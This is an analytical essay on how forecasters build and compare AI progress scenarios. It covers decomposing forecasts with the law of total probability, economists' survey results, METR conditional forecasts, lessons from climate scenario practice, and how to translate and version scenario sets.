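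Climate researchers had a similar dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without stating how likely any of them was. Partly on the basis of these scenarios, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge the danger without knowing how likely the top of the range was. He argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own.

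Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences relies on repeated observations, whereas society's future happens only once and depends on decisions people haven't made. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with expert opinion that only looked precise.

Later events gave Schneider's warning some support. Climate researchers produced a new set of emissions pathways, again without probabilities, and many studies and news reports treated the highest one as "business as usual". In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Readers of AI scenarios could make the same mistake with a name such as "Progress Continues", which sounds like the default.

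Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about human decisions also applies to AI. If a high probability of transformative advance persuaded governments to restrict the training of new models, the forecast could help prevent the advance it predicted. But this is a reason for forecasters to state what they assume about policy, and they can also give separate probabilities for futures with and without restrictions.

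The objection about false precision is easier to answer, because organisers can publish the spread of answers alongside the average. In LEAP's first wave, the middle half of experts' answers for "rapid" ran from 10% to 30%. That range shows their disagreement far better than the single figure of 23%, though it is also a range of predicted vote shares.

A rough range is often enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution costs €1 million and would prevent a loss of €20 million, but only if AI advance is transformative. Ignoring other considerations, it is worth paying for if the probability of transformative advance is above 5%, so officials could go ahead if experts' estimates ranged from 10% to 30%. If the precaution cost €4 million, the threshold would be 20%, which is inside that range, and officials would need to find out why the experts disagreed.

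## Giving many forecasters the same scenarios

Two experts who forecast different economic growth for 2050 may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Organisers can't tell which from the overall forecasts, but they can separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving both experts the same scenarios and asking each how probable every scenario is and how much growth they expect under it.

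### Splitting a forecast into its parts

The method relies on the law of total probability. If a set has three scenarios, S₁, S₂ and S₃, the expected value of a quantity Y is:

E(Y) = P(S₁) × E(Y if S₁) + P(S₂) × E(Y if S₂) + P(S₃) × E(Y if S₃)

The law holds only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. In an invented example, two forecasters estimate annual growth:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall growth |
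|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's probability | 20% | 50% | 30% | |
| Clara's growth forecast | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.5% |
| Daniel's probability | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Daniel's growth forecast | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1.2 + 0.75 + 0.55 = 2.5% |

Clara and Daniel both forecast 2.5% growth, but for different reasons. Clara thinks AI may well advance quickly but won't change the economy much. Daniel doubts that AI will advance quickly, but thinks growth would more than double if it did. If rapid progress became certain, Clara would raise her forecast to 3.0% and Daniel would raise his to 5.5%.

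Swapping the numbers shows how much each part matters. If Daniel adopted Clara's probabilities but kept his own growth forecasts, his overall forecast would rise to 3.3%. If he adopted her growth forecasts but kept his own probabilities, it would fall to 2.2%.

The law also lets the organisers check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. If Daniel had given 3.5% as his overall forecast, at least one of his numbers would have to be wrong, and the organisers could ask him which one he wanted to change.

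### The survey of economists

Karger and colleagues used this design for the US economy in a survey that ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Their respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts they invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the responses by experience and continent, which made little difference. But reweighting can't correct for a special interest in AI among people willing to spend a day answering questions about it.

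Everyone read the same three scenarios for the end of 2030, which range from AI as a capable assistant to AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios closely resemble LEAP's, with similar rules on cost, reliability and choosing the best match. Respondents also read a warning that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay the use of AI's capabilities. As in LEAP, they had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so their forecasts are not quite probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

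Respondents then forecast growth, employment, inequality and other quantities, overall and under each scenario. In the table, the probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in early 2026.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
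| Moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Annual growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, if "rapid" | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if "rapid" | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, yet their overall growth forecast of 2.5% was barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. Karger and colleagues found several explanations in the economists' written comments. Electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Even under "rapid", no group's median came close to the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed. But the economists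 were much less certain about growth in that scenario, with median 10th and 90th percentiles of 1% and 7% for the late 2040s.

Comparing scenarios also gives a rough estimate of AI's effect on employment. The economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Among about 270 million adults, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that AI may not cause the whole difference, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs in other ways too. For example, rapid progress might be more likely in a rich, stable economy, which would itself affect employment.

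### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that forecasters differ mainly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, not because they disagree about the economics. Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the spread of forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion.

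They measured the spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. To see how the method works, imagine drawing a growth rate in three steps. First pick a scenario, using the group's average probabilities. Then pick a forecaster, favouring those who gave that scenario a higher probability. Finally, pick a growth rate from the range that the forecaster considers possible in that scenario. The variance of many such draws has four sources, and Karger and colleagues illustrate them with two hypothetical forecasters:

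| | Probability of "rapid" | Growth if "rapid" | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

A gave "rapid" four times the probability that B did, so A's forecast counts four times as much in the average for that scenario, which is 7.6%. The average for the other scenarios, weighted by the probability each forecaster gave them, is 2.24%, which is 5.36 points lower. A and B each differ by 15 percentage points from their average probability of 25% for "rapid". The variance due to their disagreement about capability is therefore (0.15 × 5.36)² = 0.65, or 11% of the total of 6.05. Their disagreement about growth within the scenarios contributes only 3%.

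The economists' real forecasts show a very different pattern:

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario (effects) | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities (capability) | 11% | 0.3% |

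The economists' disagreement about effects contributed about 50 times as much to the variance as their disagreement about capability. Most of the variance, though, came from each economist's own uncertainty.

The economists still disagreed about how fast AI would progress. The middle half of their probabilities for slow progress ran from 17% to 60%. But such differences have little effect on growth forecasts when forecasters expect similar growth in each scenario. The published figures imply that the economists expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher under "rapid" than otherwise. Raising the probability of "rapid" from 7% to 20% would therefore raise an economist's overall forecast by just 0.13 points. If the gap were ten points, the same disagreement about probabilities would contribute 100 times as much variance to the forecasts, because the gap is squared. The finding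 depends on the economists' shared belief that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly.

The method also counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only overall and under "rapid", so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios and work out the forecast for the pair by subtraction:

growth if not rapid = (overall growth − P(rapid) × growth if rapid) / (1 − P(rapid))

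Two economists could agree about growth in every scenario but split their probability differently between the slow and moderate scenarios. Their forecasts for the combined scenario would then differ, and the method would count this as disagreement about effects. But the median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, at 2.0% and 2.6%. By a rough estimate from the spread of the economists' probabilities, this mistake accounts for about 1% of the total variance, so most of the 16.1% would remain.

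For some respondents, the same subtraction gave a negative variance, which is impossible, so Karger and colleagues excluded those forecasts. According to their table, this removed 6% to 16% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, and up to 42% of the public's.

A comparison with LEAP supports their conclusion. In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the survey. Its median economist gave the "rapid" scenario a 20% probability, twice that of the median economist in the main survey, but the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5% in both. LEAP's computer scientists and economists disagreed more about AI's effects than about its progress. The computer scientists gave "rapid" a 15% probability but expected 5.0% growth in that scenario, compared with the economists' 3.0%.

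Cunningham may still be right about the wider debate. Some of the forecasts he compared assume very different AI systems, and the survey included few people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also capped growth forecasts at 10% a year when they calculated the variance. Mainstream economists may therefore disagree with each other mostly about AI's effects, and with the most optimistic AI researchers mostly about its capability.

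### Whether respondents pictured the same world

Separating the two kinds of disagreement works only if a scenario means the same thing to everyone. Suppose two economists both expect 3% growth if AI can do all office work, and 5% if robots can also do most physical work. If one takes "rapid" to mean the first and the other takes it to mean the second, their forecasts will differ by two percentage points. The method will count this as disagreement about effects, even though they agree on the effects in both cases.

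Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its influence was limited. In their written comments, respondents who departed from the scenario text usually assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. Because most departed in the same way, these departures are less likely to explain differences between respondents, but some forecasts for "rapid" still describe a world with weaker robots than the text does.

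A related problem is that the top level has no upper limit, so some respondents may imagine far more advanced AI under "rapid" than others do. This probably matters most among AI experts. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the late 2040s under "rapid" ranged from 3.1% to 10%.

Organisers could test for both problems by asking respondents, after each conditional forecast, what they had assumed about a few specific abilities. They could also give a second group a scenario without the robots. If the growth forecasts barely changed, it wouldn't matter much how respondents had pictured the robots.

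### Why medians don't add up

The law of total probability applies to means, but Karger and colleagues mainly report medians. Multiplying the average probabilities by the median forecasts for each scenario gives the following results:

| Group and quantity | Calculated from the scenarios | Reported overall median |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, growth 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
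| Economists, participation in 2050 | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| AI experts, growth 2045–2049 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The economists' figures match closely, but the AI experts' differ by 0.7 points. The AI experts could still be consistent, because a forecaster's median can differ from their mean. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a scenario with growth of exactly 2% and a 40% chance to one with growth of exactly 4%. The mean is 2.8%, but the median is 2%, because growth is more likely than not to be 2%. Medians tend to fall below means when an unlikely scenario would raise growth a lot, and many AI experts see rapid progress that way.

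Even a group's means don't combine into its mean overall forecast if organisers average the probabilities and the growth forecasts separately. Clara and Daniel give "rapid" an average probability of 20%, and their growth forecasts for it average 4.25%. Using such averages for every scenario gives an overall forecast of 2.63%, although Clara and Daniel both said 2.5%. Organisers get 2.5% if they weight each forecast by the probability its author gave the scenario. Clara's 3.0% then counts three times as much as Daniel's 5.5%, and the average for "rapid" falls to about 3.6%.

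It is therefore better to check that each respondent's numbers are consistent with each other before combining them with other people's. Karger and colleagues did this and invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them. Medians at least allow a weaker test, since a forecaster's overall median must lie between the lowest and highest of their scenario medians.

### Using a 2030 scenario for a 2050 forecast

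The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050, and respondents had to decide how AI would develop in the 20 years between. This could hide a large disagreement about capability. Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 2% in 2050 without human-level AI and 6% with it. If both are asked to assume slow progress to 2030, one sees a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and the other sees a 60% chance. Their forecasts will be 2.4% and 4.4%, and the method would again record a disagreement about economics when they disagree only about AI.

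The results are consistent with this. Under the slow scenario, the middle half of AI experts' growth forecasts ran from 1.9% to 2.6% for the late 2020s, but from 1.9% to 4.3% for the late 2040s. Some experts probably expected AI to speed up after a slow start. For labour force participation, the share of variance that Karger and colleagues attribute to disagreement about effects rose from 16% in 2030 to 62% in 2050 among AI experts, and from 12% to 40% among economists. Part of this increase arises because long-term forecasts are harder, and the survey can't show how much is due to different expectations about AI.

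The finding about effects is therefore more reliable for 2030 than for 2050. For a 2050 forecast, organisers should describe AI in 2050, or at least ask forecasters how likely each level is at a later date.

### Test results instead of scenarios

Organisers can also ask people to assume a particular test result, which leaves less room for interpretation than several pages of prose. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2025 with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, in the pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants first estimated the overall chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as six years had before. They then estimated the chance again, assuming various hypothetical test results.

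METR defined progress by "effective compute", or how much more computing power developers would have needed, using older methods, to match a newer model. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold.

When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median probability rose only from 20% to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from different expectations about what AI would be able to do.

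The total-probability check limits those expectations. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 8% overall and 18% after a particular result can give that result a probability of at most 44%, because 0.44 × 18% already accounts for the whole 8%. This limit is exact for an individual but only a rough guide for a group's medians.

A strong score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that take about a day, had little influence on either group's forecasts. Many participants already expected AI to reach such a score by 2027, and a condition that forecasters consider almost certain can't change their forecasts much, even if it is relevant.

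Test results did not settle the disagreement about AI's effects. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained.

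The pilot had some of the same problems as the prose scenarios. Experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply human-level AI, but superforecasters were divided. METR's definition also relies on an imaginary panel to judge when two models are equally valuable. The pilot had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger survey. A test result covers only one kind of ability, so this method suits a question about AI research better than one about the whole economy. For the economy, organisers could add a few test results to a prose scenario so that respondents at least share those facts.

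### How climate researchers share scenarios

Climate researchers have used shared scenarios for decades. After the dispute of 2001, the IPCC left the next set to the research community, which divided it into two parts. The Representative Concentration Pathways specify greenhouse gas levels year by year to 2100. Each is named after its extra heating in 2100, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe how societies could develop, with figures for population, education and economic output. One describes a shift towards sustainability, and another growing rivalry between regions.

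Researchers can combine a society from one part with a level of heating from the other and ask how much harder it would be to limit warming to the same level in a divided world than in a cooperative one. This is like asking how the same AI would affect economies with different laws or rates of adoption.

The system took about a decade to build. Several teams used models of energy and the economy to estimate emissions under each social pathway, and researchers chose one version of each pathway as the standard. They adjusted the emissions figures so that every pathway started from the same historical level, then converted the figures into maps that climate models could use. An international project specified which scenarios each modelling team should run and how to record the results.

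Shared inputs let researchers see where their disagreements came from. In 2009, Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton used an earlier set of scenarios to divide the uncertainty in climate projections among scenarios, models and natural variability, much as Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' forecasts. For global temperature, the choice of scenario mattered little in the first few decades but was the largest source of uncertainty by 2100.

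AI forecasting lacks several things that make shared scenarios possible in climate research. Economists receive a scenario as text, which each of them may interpret differently, whereas climate models all receive the same numbers. There is also no accepted unit for combining AI's abilities in writing, software and robotics, as there is for combining the heating effects of different gases. Climate researchers can test their models against a century of observations, but nobody has a record of forecasting an economy with human-level AI.

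Causes and effects are also less separate for AI than for climate. AI's effects on the economy determine how much money companies have to train the next systems, so capability in 2040 depends partly on economic effects in 2035. Climate damage can also reduce emissions by slowing the economy, but researchers usually leave this out of the shared pathways.

AI scenarios also go out of date much faster than climate scenarios. Climate researchers used the same concentration pathways for about a decade, while AI passed the OECD's four-hour ceiling within about four months of the baseline date. A set of AI scenarios would need frequent numbered editions, with a few questions that stay the same in each. The climate pathways also cover every year to 2100, and it would be easy to do something similar for AI by describing each decade to 2050, so that economists don't have to invent the last 20 years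 themselves.

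## Translating between scenario sets that differ

Suppose one institute gives a plateau a 5% probability while a panel of experts gives slow progress 28%. The gap might reflect a real disagreement about AI, or only different definitions, dates or questions. To find out, an analyst has to translate one set of scenarios into the terms of the other, which usually loses some information.

Scenario names are a poor guide to which scenarios match across sets. In CFG's scenario "The Plateau", models have grown smarter by 2026, but they still fail at basic reasoning and a shortage of data limits further progress. A forecaster using a mid-2025 baseline could reasonably classify this as an incremental advance rather than a plateau.

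### Aligning two sets

Before comparing any probabilities, the analyst should check whether the two sets agree on six points:

- **Baseline date:** which systems count as "today", and whether that date moves when the organisers update the set.
- **Target date:** the day on which someone judges the outcome.
- **Date of the forecast:** when the forecasters answered, and so what they could have known.
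- **Measured quantity:** ability, speed, autonomy or effect.
- **Success rate:** how reliably, and at what cost, AI has to perform a task.
- **Sorting rule:** how an uneven result ends up in one scenario.

When scenario sets differ, converting the definitions is usually safer than adjusting the probabilities. For example, two sets may define time horizons at different success rates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR put the model's horizon at a 50% success rate at 16 hours or more, at least five times as long. If that ratio held for later systems, a boundary of 40 hours at 50% would correspond to about 8 hours or less at 80%.

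Some differences between scenario sets can't be resolved by conversion alone. A forecaster's probability for 2029 is little help in inferring their probability for 2030 unless they also state how likely AI is to change level between those years. Converting a set defined by economic effects into one defined by ability requires a theory of how the two are related.

### Adding probabilities and stating ranges

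Once both sets use the same measure and date, the analyst can put their boundaries on one scale. Suppose set A has four levels of task horizon, with boundaries at 24, 184 and 7,300 hours. Set B has three levels, with boundaries at 184 and 1,000 hours, and a forecaster has given probabilities only for set B:

| Level in set B | Probability | Levels in set A that it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Under 184 hours | 40% | Plateau, incremental |
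| 184 to under 1,000 hours | 35% | Substantial |
| 1,000 hours or more | 25% | Substantial, transformative |

For each level in set A, the lowest possible probability is the sum of the probabilities of the set B levels that lie entirely inside it. The highest is the sum for all the set B levels that overlap it. "Substantial" therefore has a probability between 35% and 60% (35% + 25%), "transformative" between 0% and 25%, and "plateau" and "incremental" each between 0% and 40%.

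The ranges are linked. If "plateau" gets 10%, "incremental" must get 30%, because the two add up to exactly 40%. That total is exact because both sets have a boundary at 184 hours. An analyst who needs a firm number should therefore report the probability of being above or below a shared boundary.

In the other direction, 10% on set A's plateau and 30% on its incremental advance convert to exactly 40% on set B's lowest level. A detailed set is easy to merge into a coarser one if none of its levels crosses the coarser set's boundaries. For example, GO-Science's five scenarios fall into three trajectories. If someone rewrote the five so that they didn't overlap and covered every future, the probability of each trajectory would be the sum of its scenarios' probabilities.

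An analyst who splits a range's probability evenly between scenarios, such as 20% for "plateau" and 20% for "incremental", should label the split as an assumption, because the forecaster didn't give it and might consider a plateau almost impossible. It is better to ask the forecaster, "If the horizon is under 184 hours, how likely is it to be under 24?"

Conditional forecasts have to be averaged, not added. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Someone who wants a forecast for a plateau can't simply use the slow-progress figure. Suppose a forecaster's slow scenario combines a one-in-five chance of a plateau with 2.05 million deaths and a four-in-five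 chance of modest progress with 1.55 million. The average is 0.2 × 2.05 + 0.8 × 1.55 = 1.65 million, which matches the forecast for neither case.

### The appliedAI Institute's probabilities

As of August 2026, the appliedAI Institute assigns probabilities of 5% to "Plateau", 50% to "Continued Pace" and 45% to "Accelerated Pace" over 36 months. It justifies the 5% by arguing that all its technical drivers show strong progress, that investment is enormous and that "no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation". It calls "Continued Pace" the most defensible extrapolation from current trends. It supports "Accelerated Pace" by citing the timelines of AI company leaders and early signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

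The institute's projections differ only in speed. Three of the four levels from plateau to transformative advance also describe speed, but the top level describes ability, so the translation is least certain for that level.

The simplest translation equates "Plateau" with plateau and "Accelerated Pace" with transformative advance. "Continued Pace" then has to cover both incremental and substantial advance. Its description, progress at roughly the pace of recent years, fits substantial advance best. But "Continued Pace" may also be the closest of the three scenarios to progress at half that pace. Its 50% probability could therefore be split in any way between incremental and substantial advance.

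The institute's wording also allows broader readings. In "Accelerated Pace", very capable general-purpose AI is only a possibility, so progress could speed up without AI matching people at most tasks by 2029. That future would fall short of transformative advance and be closest to substantial advance. In "Plateau", progress "becomes incremental", so the 5% may also include some incremental advance.

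| Level | Simplest translation | With the broader readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | 0% to 5% |
| Incremental advance | 0% to 50% | 0% to 55% |
| Substantial advance | 0% to 50% | 0% to 95% |
| Transformative advance | 45% | 0% to 45% |

The right-hand column is almost useless for any single level, but under both translations the probability of at least a substantial advance is between 45% and 95%. This is because all of "Accelerated Pace" is at least a substantial advance, and so is some unknown part of "Continued Pace".

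The dates add a smaller uncertainty. The institute published the set in March 2026 and last updated it on 6 August, so "the next 36 months" could end in March or August 2029. It also describes each percentage as the chance that a projection will "materialize within" that period, which suits an event, such as a model's release, better than a pace of progress. If AI progressed at the usual pace until 2028 and then reached a plateau, both projections would have materialised. The percentages add up to 100%, so the institute presumably means the pace over the whole period.

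### Why these figures can't be compared with LEAP's

In LEAP, the expert survey that Murphy and colleagues describe, experts estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Their figures were 28% for "slow", 49% for "moderate" and 23% for "rapid". These are not probabilities of the scenarios, so comparing them with the appliedAI Institute's 5%, 50% and 45% does not show that the experts are much more sceptical.

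The two sets would still be hard to compare if LEAP had asked for probabilities. LEAP describes abilities at the end of 2030, while the institute describes the speed of progress until some point in 2029. LEAP's "slow" includes a complete standstill as well as AI that has become a capable assistant, whereas the institute's "Plateau" allows only marginal gains. One forecaster could hold both sets of beliefs without contradiction:

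| | LEAP "slow" | LEAP "moderate" | LEAP "rapid" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plateau" | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| "Continued Pace" | 23% | 27% | 0% | 50% |
| "Accelerated Pace" | 0% | 22% | 23% | 45% |
| Total | 28% | 49% | 23% | 100% |

The 22% for "Accelerated Pace" and "moderate" could cover worlds in which software progress accelerates but robots lag behind, making LEAP's "moderate" scenario the closest match. The 23% for "Continued Pace" and "slow" could cover worlds in which progress continues at its usual pace but doesn't reach LEAP's five-day software jobs. These two percentages are invented, and many other combinations would give the same totals, so the published figures don't show whether the institute and the experts agree.

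LEAP's panel also answered in summer 2025, about a year before the institute's August update, and forecasters' views changed in the meantime. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale both in 2025 and in spring 2026. Experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The change is modest, but part of any difference between a 2025 survey and a 2026 one may be due to new information.

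### Translating through dates

Organisers can avoid many of these problems by asking when AI will pass certain thresholds. For each threshold, forecasters give the probability that AI will have passed it by a date T. If F₁(T) is that probability for a lower threshold and F₂(T) for the next one up, the probability that AI is between them at date T is:

P(between the thresholds at T) = F₁(T) − F₂(T)

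The probability of the lowest level is 1 − F₁(T), and that of the highest level is the probability for the top threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives these answers:

| Threshold | Passed by the end of 2029 | Passed by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour task horizon | 90% | 95% |
| 184-hour task horizon | 45% | 60% |
| Human level in all digital work | 10% | 18% |

Subtracting each row from the one above gives the probabilities of the levels:

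| Level | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | 10% | 5% |
| 24 to under 184 hours | 45% | 35% |
| 184 hours or more, below human level | 35% | 42% |
| Human level in all digital work | 10% | 18% |

An analyst can now compare the same answers with a set that ends in 2029 and one that ends in 2030, and can estimate probabilities for years between forecast dates. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians imply a probability of about 20% that most LEAP panelists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists, and 40% by 2050. A straight line between these points gives about 31% by 2045.

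The subtraction works only if AI can't pass the higher threshold without having passed the lower one. It also requires that AI doesn't lose abilities, which is certain only if the thresholds refer to the best performance ever demonstrated.

Speeds don't work this way, because progress can speed up and slow down again. A forecaster might see a 60% chance that AI will progress at twice its recent pace at some time before the end of 2030, but only a 25% chance that it will be doing so at the end of 2030. They might also see a 50% chance of a slowdown at some time in the same period. The two "at some time" probabilities add up to 110%, since both could happen, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Organisers therefore have to ask about speed over a stated period, such as the average over 2029 and 2030.

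### The June 2026 forecasts

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel for dates of this kind, including when the "rapid" scenario would arrive. Its June article on the results mentions that question but reports no answer. The article gives dates for AGI and for a task horizon, but neither can be used as the date for "rapid", because that scenario also requires capable robots.

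LEAP asks which scenario will best match AI in 2030. A question about when "rapid" will arrive is different, because it has to specify whether "rapid" arrives when AI has all the abilities in that scenario or as soon as "rapid" is a closer match than "moderate", which could be years earlier.

For the task-horizon question, respondents forecast when AI will reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more. The median expert gives a 50% probability that this will happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

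Combining the experts' two answers gives a rough distribution for the end of 2030. The probability that AI is still below the 8-hour threshold is 50%. The probability of AGI is at most 20%, because the experts don't reach 20% until 2039. That leaves 30% to 50% for AI that has passed the 8-hour threshold but isn't AGI. The distribution is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. Organisers can avoid this by doing the subtraction for each forecaster before combining the results.

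Forecast dates can also become outdated quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on METR's chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass 8 hours in early 2027, well before the experts' median date. A forecaster who had seen the new result might have given an earlier date.

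*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the framing of a question can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Suppose different framing moved the year by which the experts give AGI a 20% chance from 2039 to 2029. Their probability of AGI by the end of 2030 would then be at least 20% instead of at most 20%. Organisers should therefore ask about every threshold in the same form. They should also check that no one gives a higher threshold a greater probability than a lower one, because the level between the two would then have a negative probability.

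### What to publish with a set

Most of the uncertainty in the appliedAI translation comes from missing definitions, which its authors could supply far more easily than anyone else. To let others translate a set, an analyst should publish:

- the full text that forecasters read, including the instructions and the exact question
- the baseline as a list of named systems with their measured scores, and the target date as a day in the calendar
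- every boundary as a number, with its unit, the version of the test, the success rate and the cost limit
- the sorting rule, with its weights and tie-break, and several uneven examples already sorted
- who answered, and when
- each forecaster's answers, without names
- the probability of having passed each threshold by at least two dates
- a table that shows how the levels correspond to those of at least one other set, with the gaps and overlaps marked.

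Individual answers are especially valuable because averages and medians hide who believes what. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. With individual answers, a later analyst can merge levels, subtract thresholds and recalculate averages without guessing how the answers fit together.

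Analysts can easily test a translation against the sorted examples. If two analysts translate the same set, each can sort the examples using their own version and compare the results with the published ones.

### Numbering the versions

The appliedAI Institute has a clear scheme for numbering versions. An annual edition gets a new first number (2.0), a quarterly update a new second number (1.1) and a minor correction a third (1.1.1). The institute also promises to explain any probability change of more than 5 percentage points. But after an update in August 2026, the page still carried the label "v1.0 (March 2026)", so two people who cite version 1.0 may have read different texts. The 5-point rule is also too coarse for small probabilities, because "Plateau" could double from 5% to 10% without requiring an explanation.

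For translation, it matters more whether an old probability still means the same thing than whether a year has passed. A version number can show this directly:

| Change | Example | New number after 1.3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a level or a probability | A boundary moves from 184 to 250 hours | 2.0.0 |
| The probabilities, with the same meaning | "Plateau" falls from 5% to 3% | 1.4.0 |
| Neither | The authors fix a spelling mistake or add a source | 1.3.3 |

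Readers could then plot all the probabilities from version 1 on one chart but would know not to continue the line into version 2. A change of wording can require a new major version even if no figure changes. The correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, for example, kept the 23% for "rapid" but changed its description from a probability to an expected vote share, so anyone who had copied only the number would have missed the change.

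When the meaning of a level changes, organisers should keep the old version online and ask at least some forecasters to answer both versions in the same month. Suppose these forecasters give a 40% probability to the levels below the old boundary of 184 hours and 47% to those below the new boundary of 250 hours. The 7-point difference comes from the change in definition. If their figure for the new boundary is 52% a year later, the 5-point rise reflects a change in their expectations.
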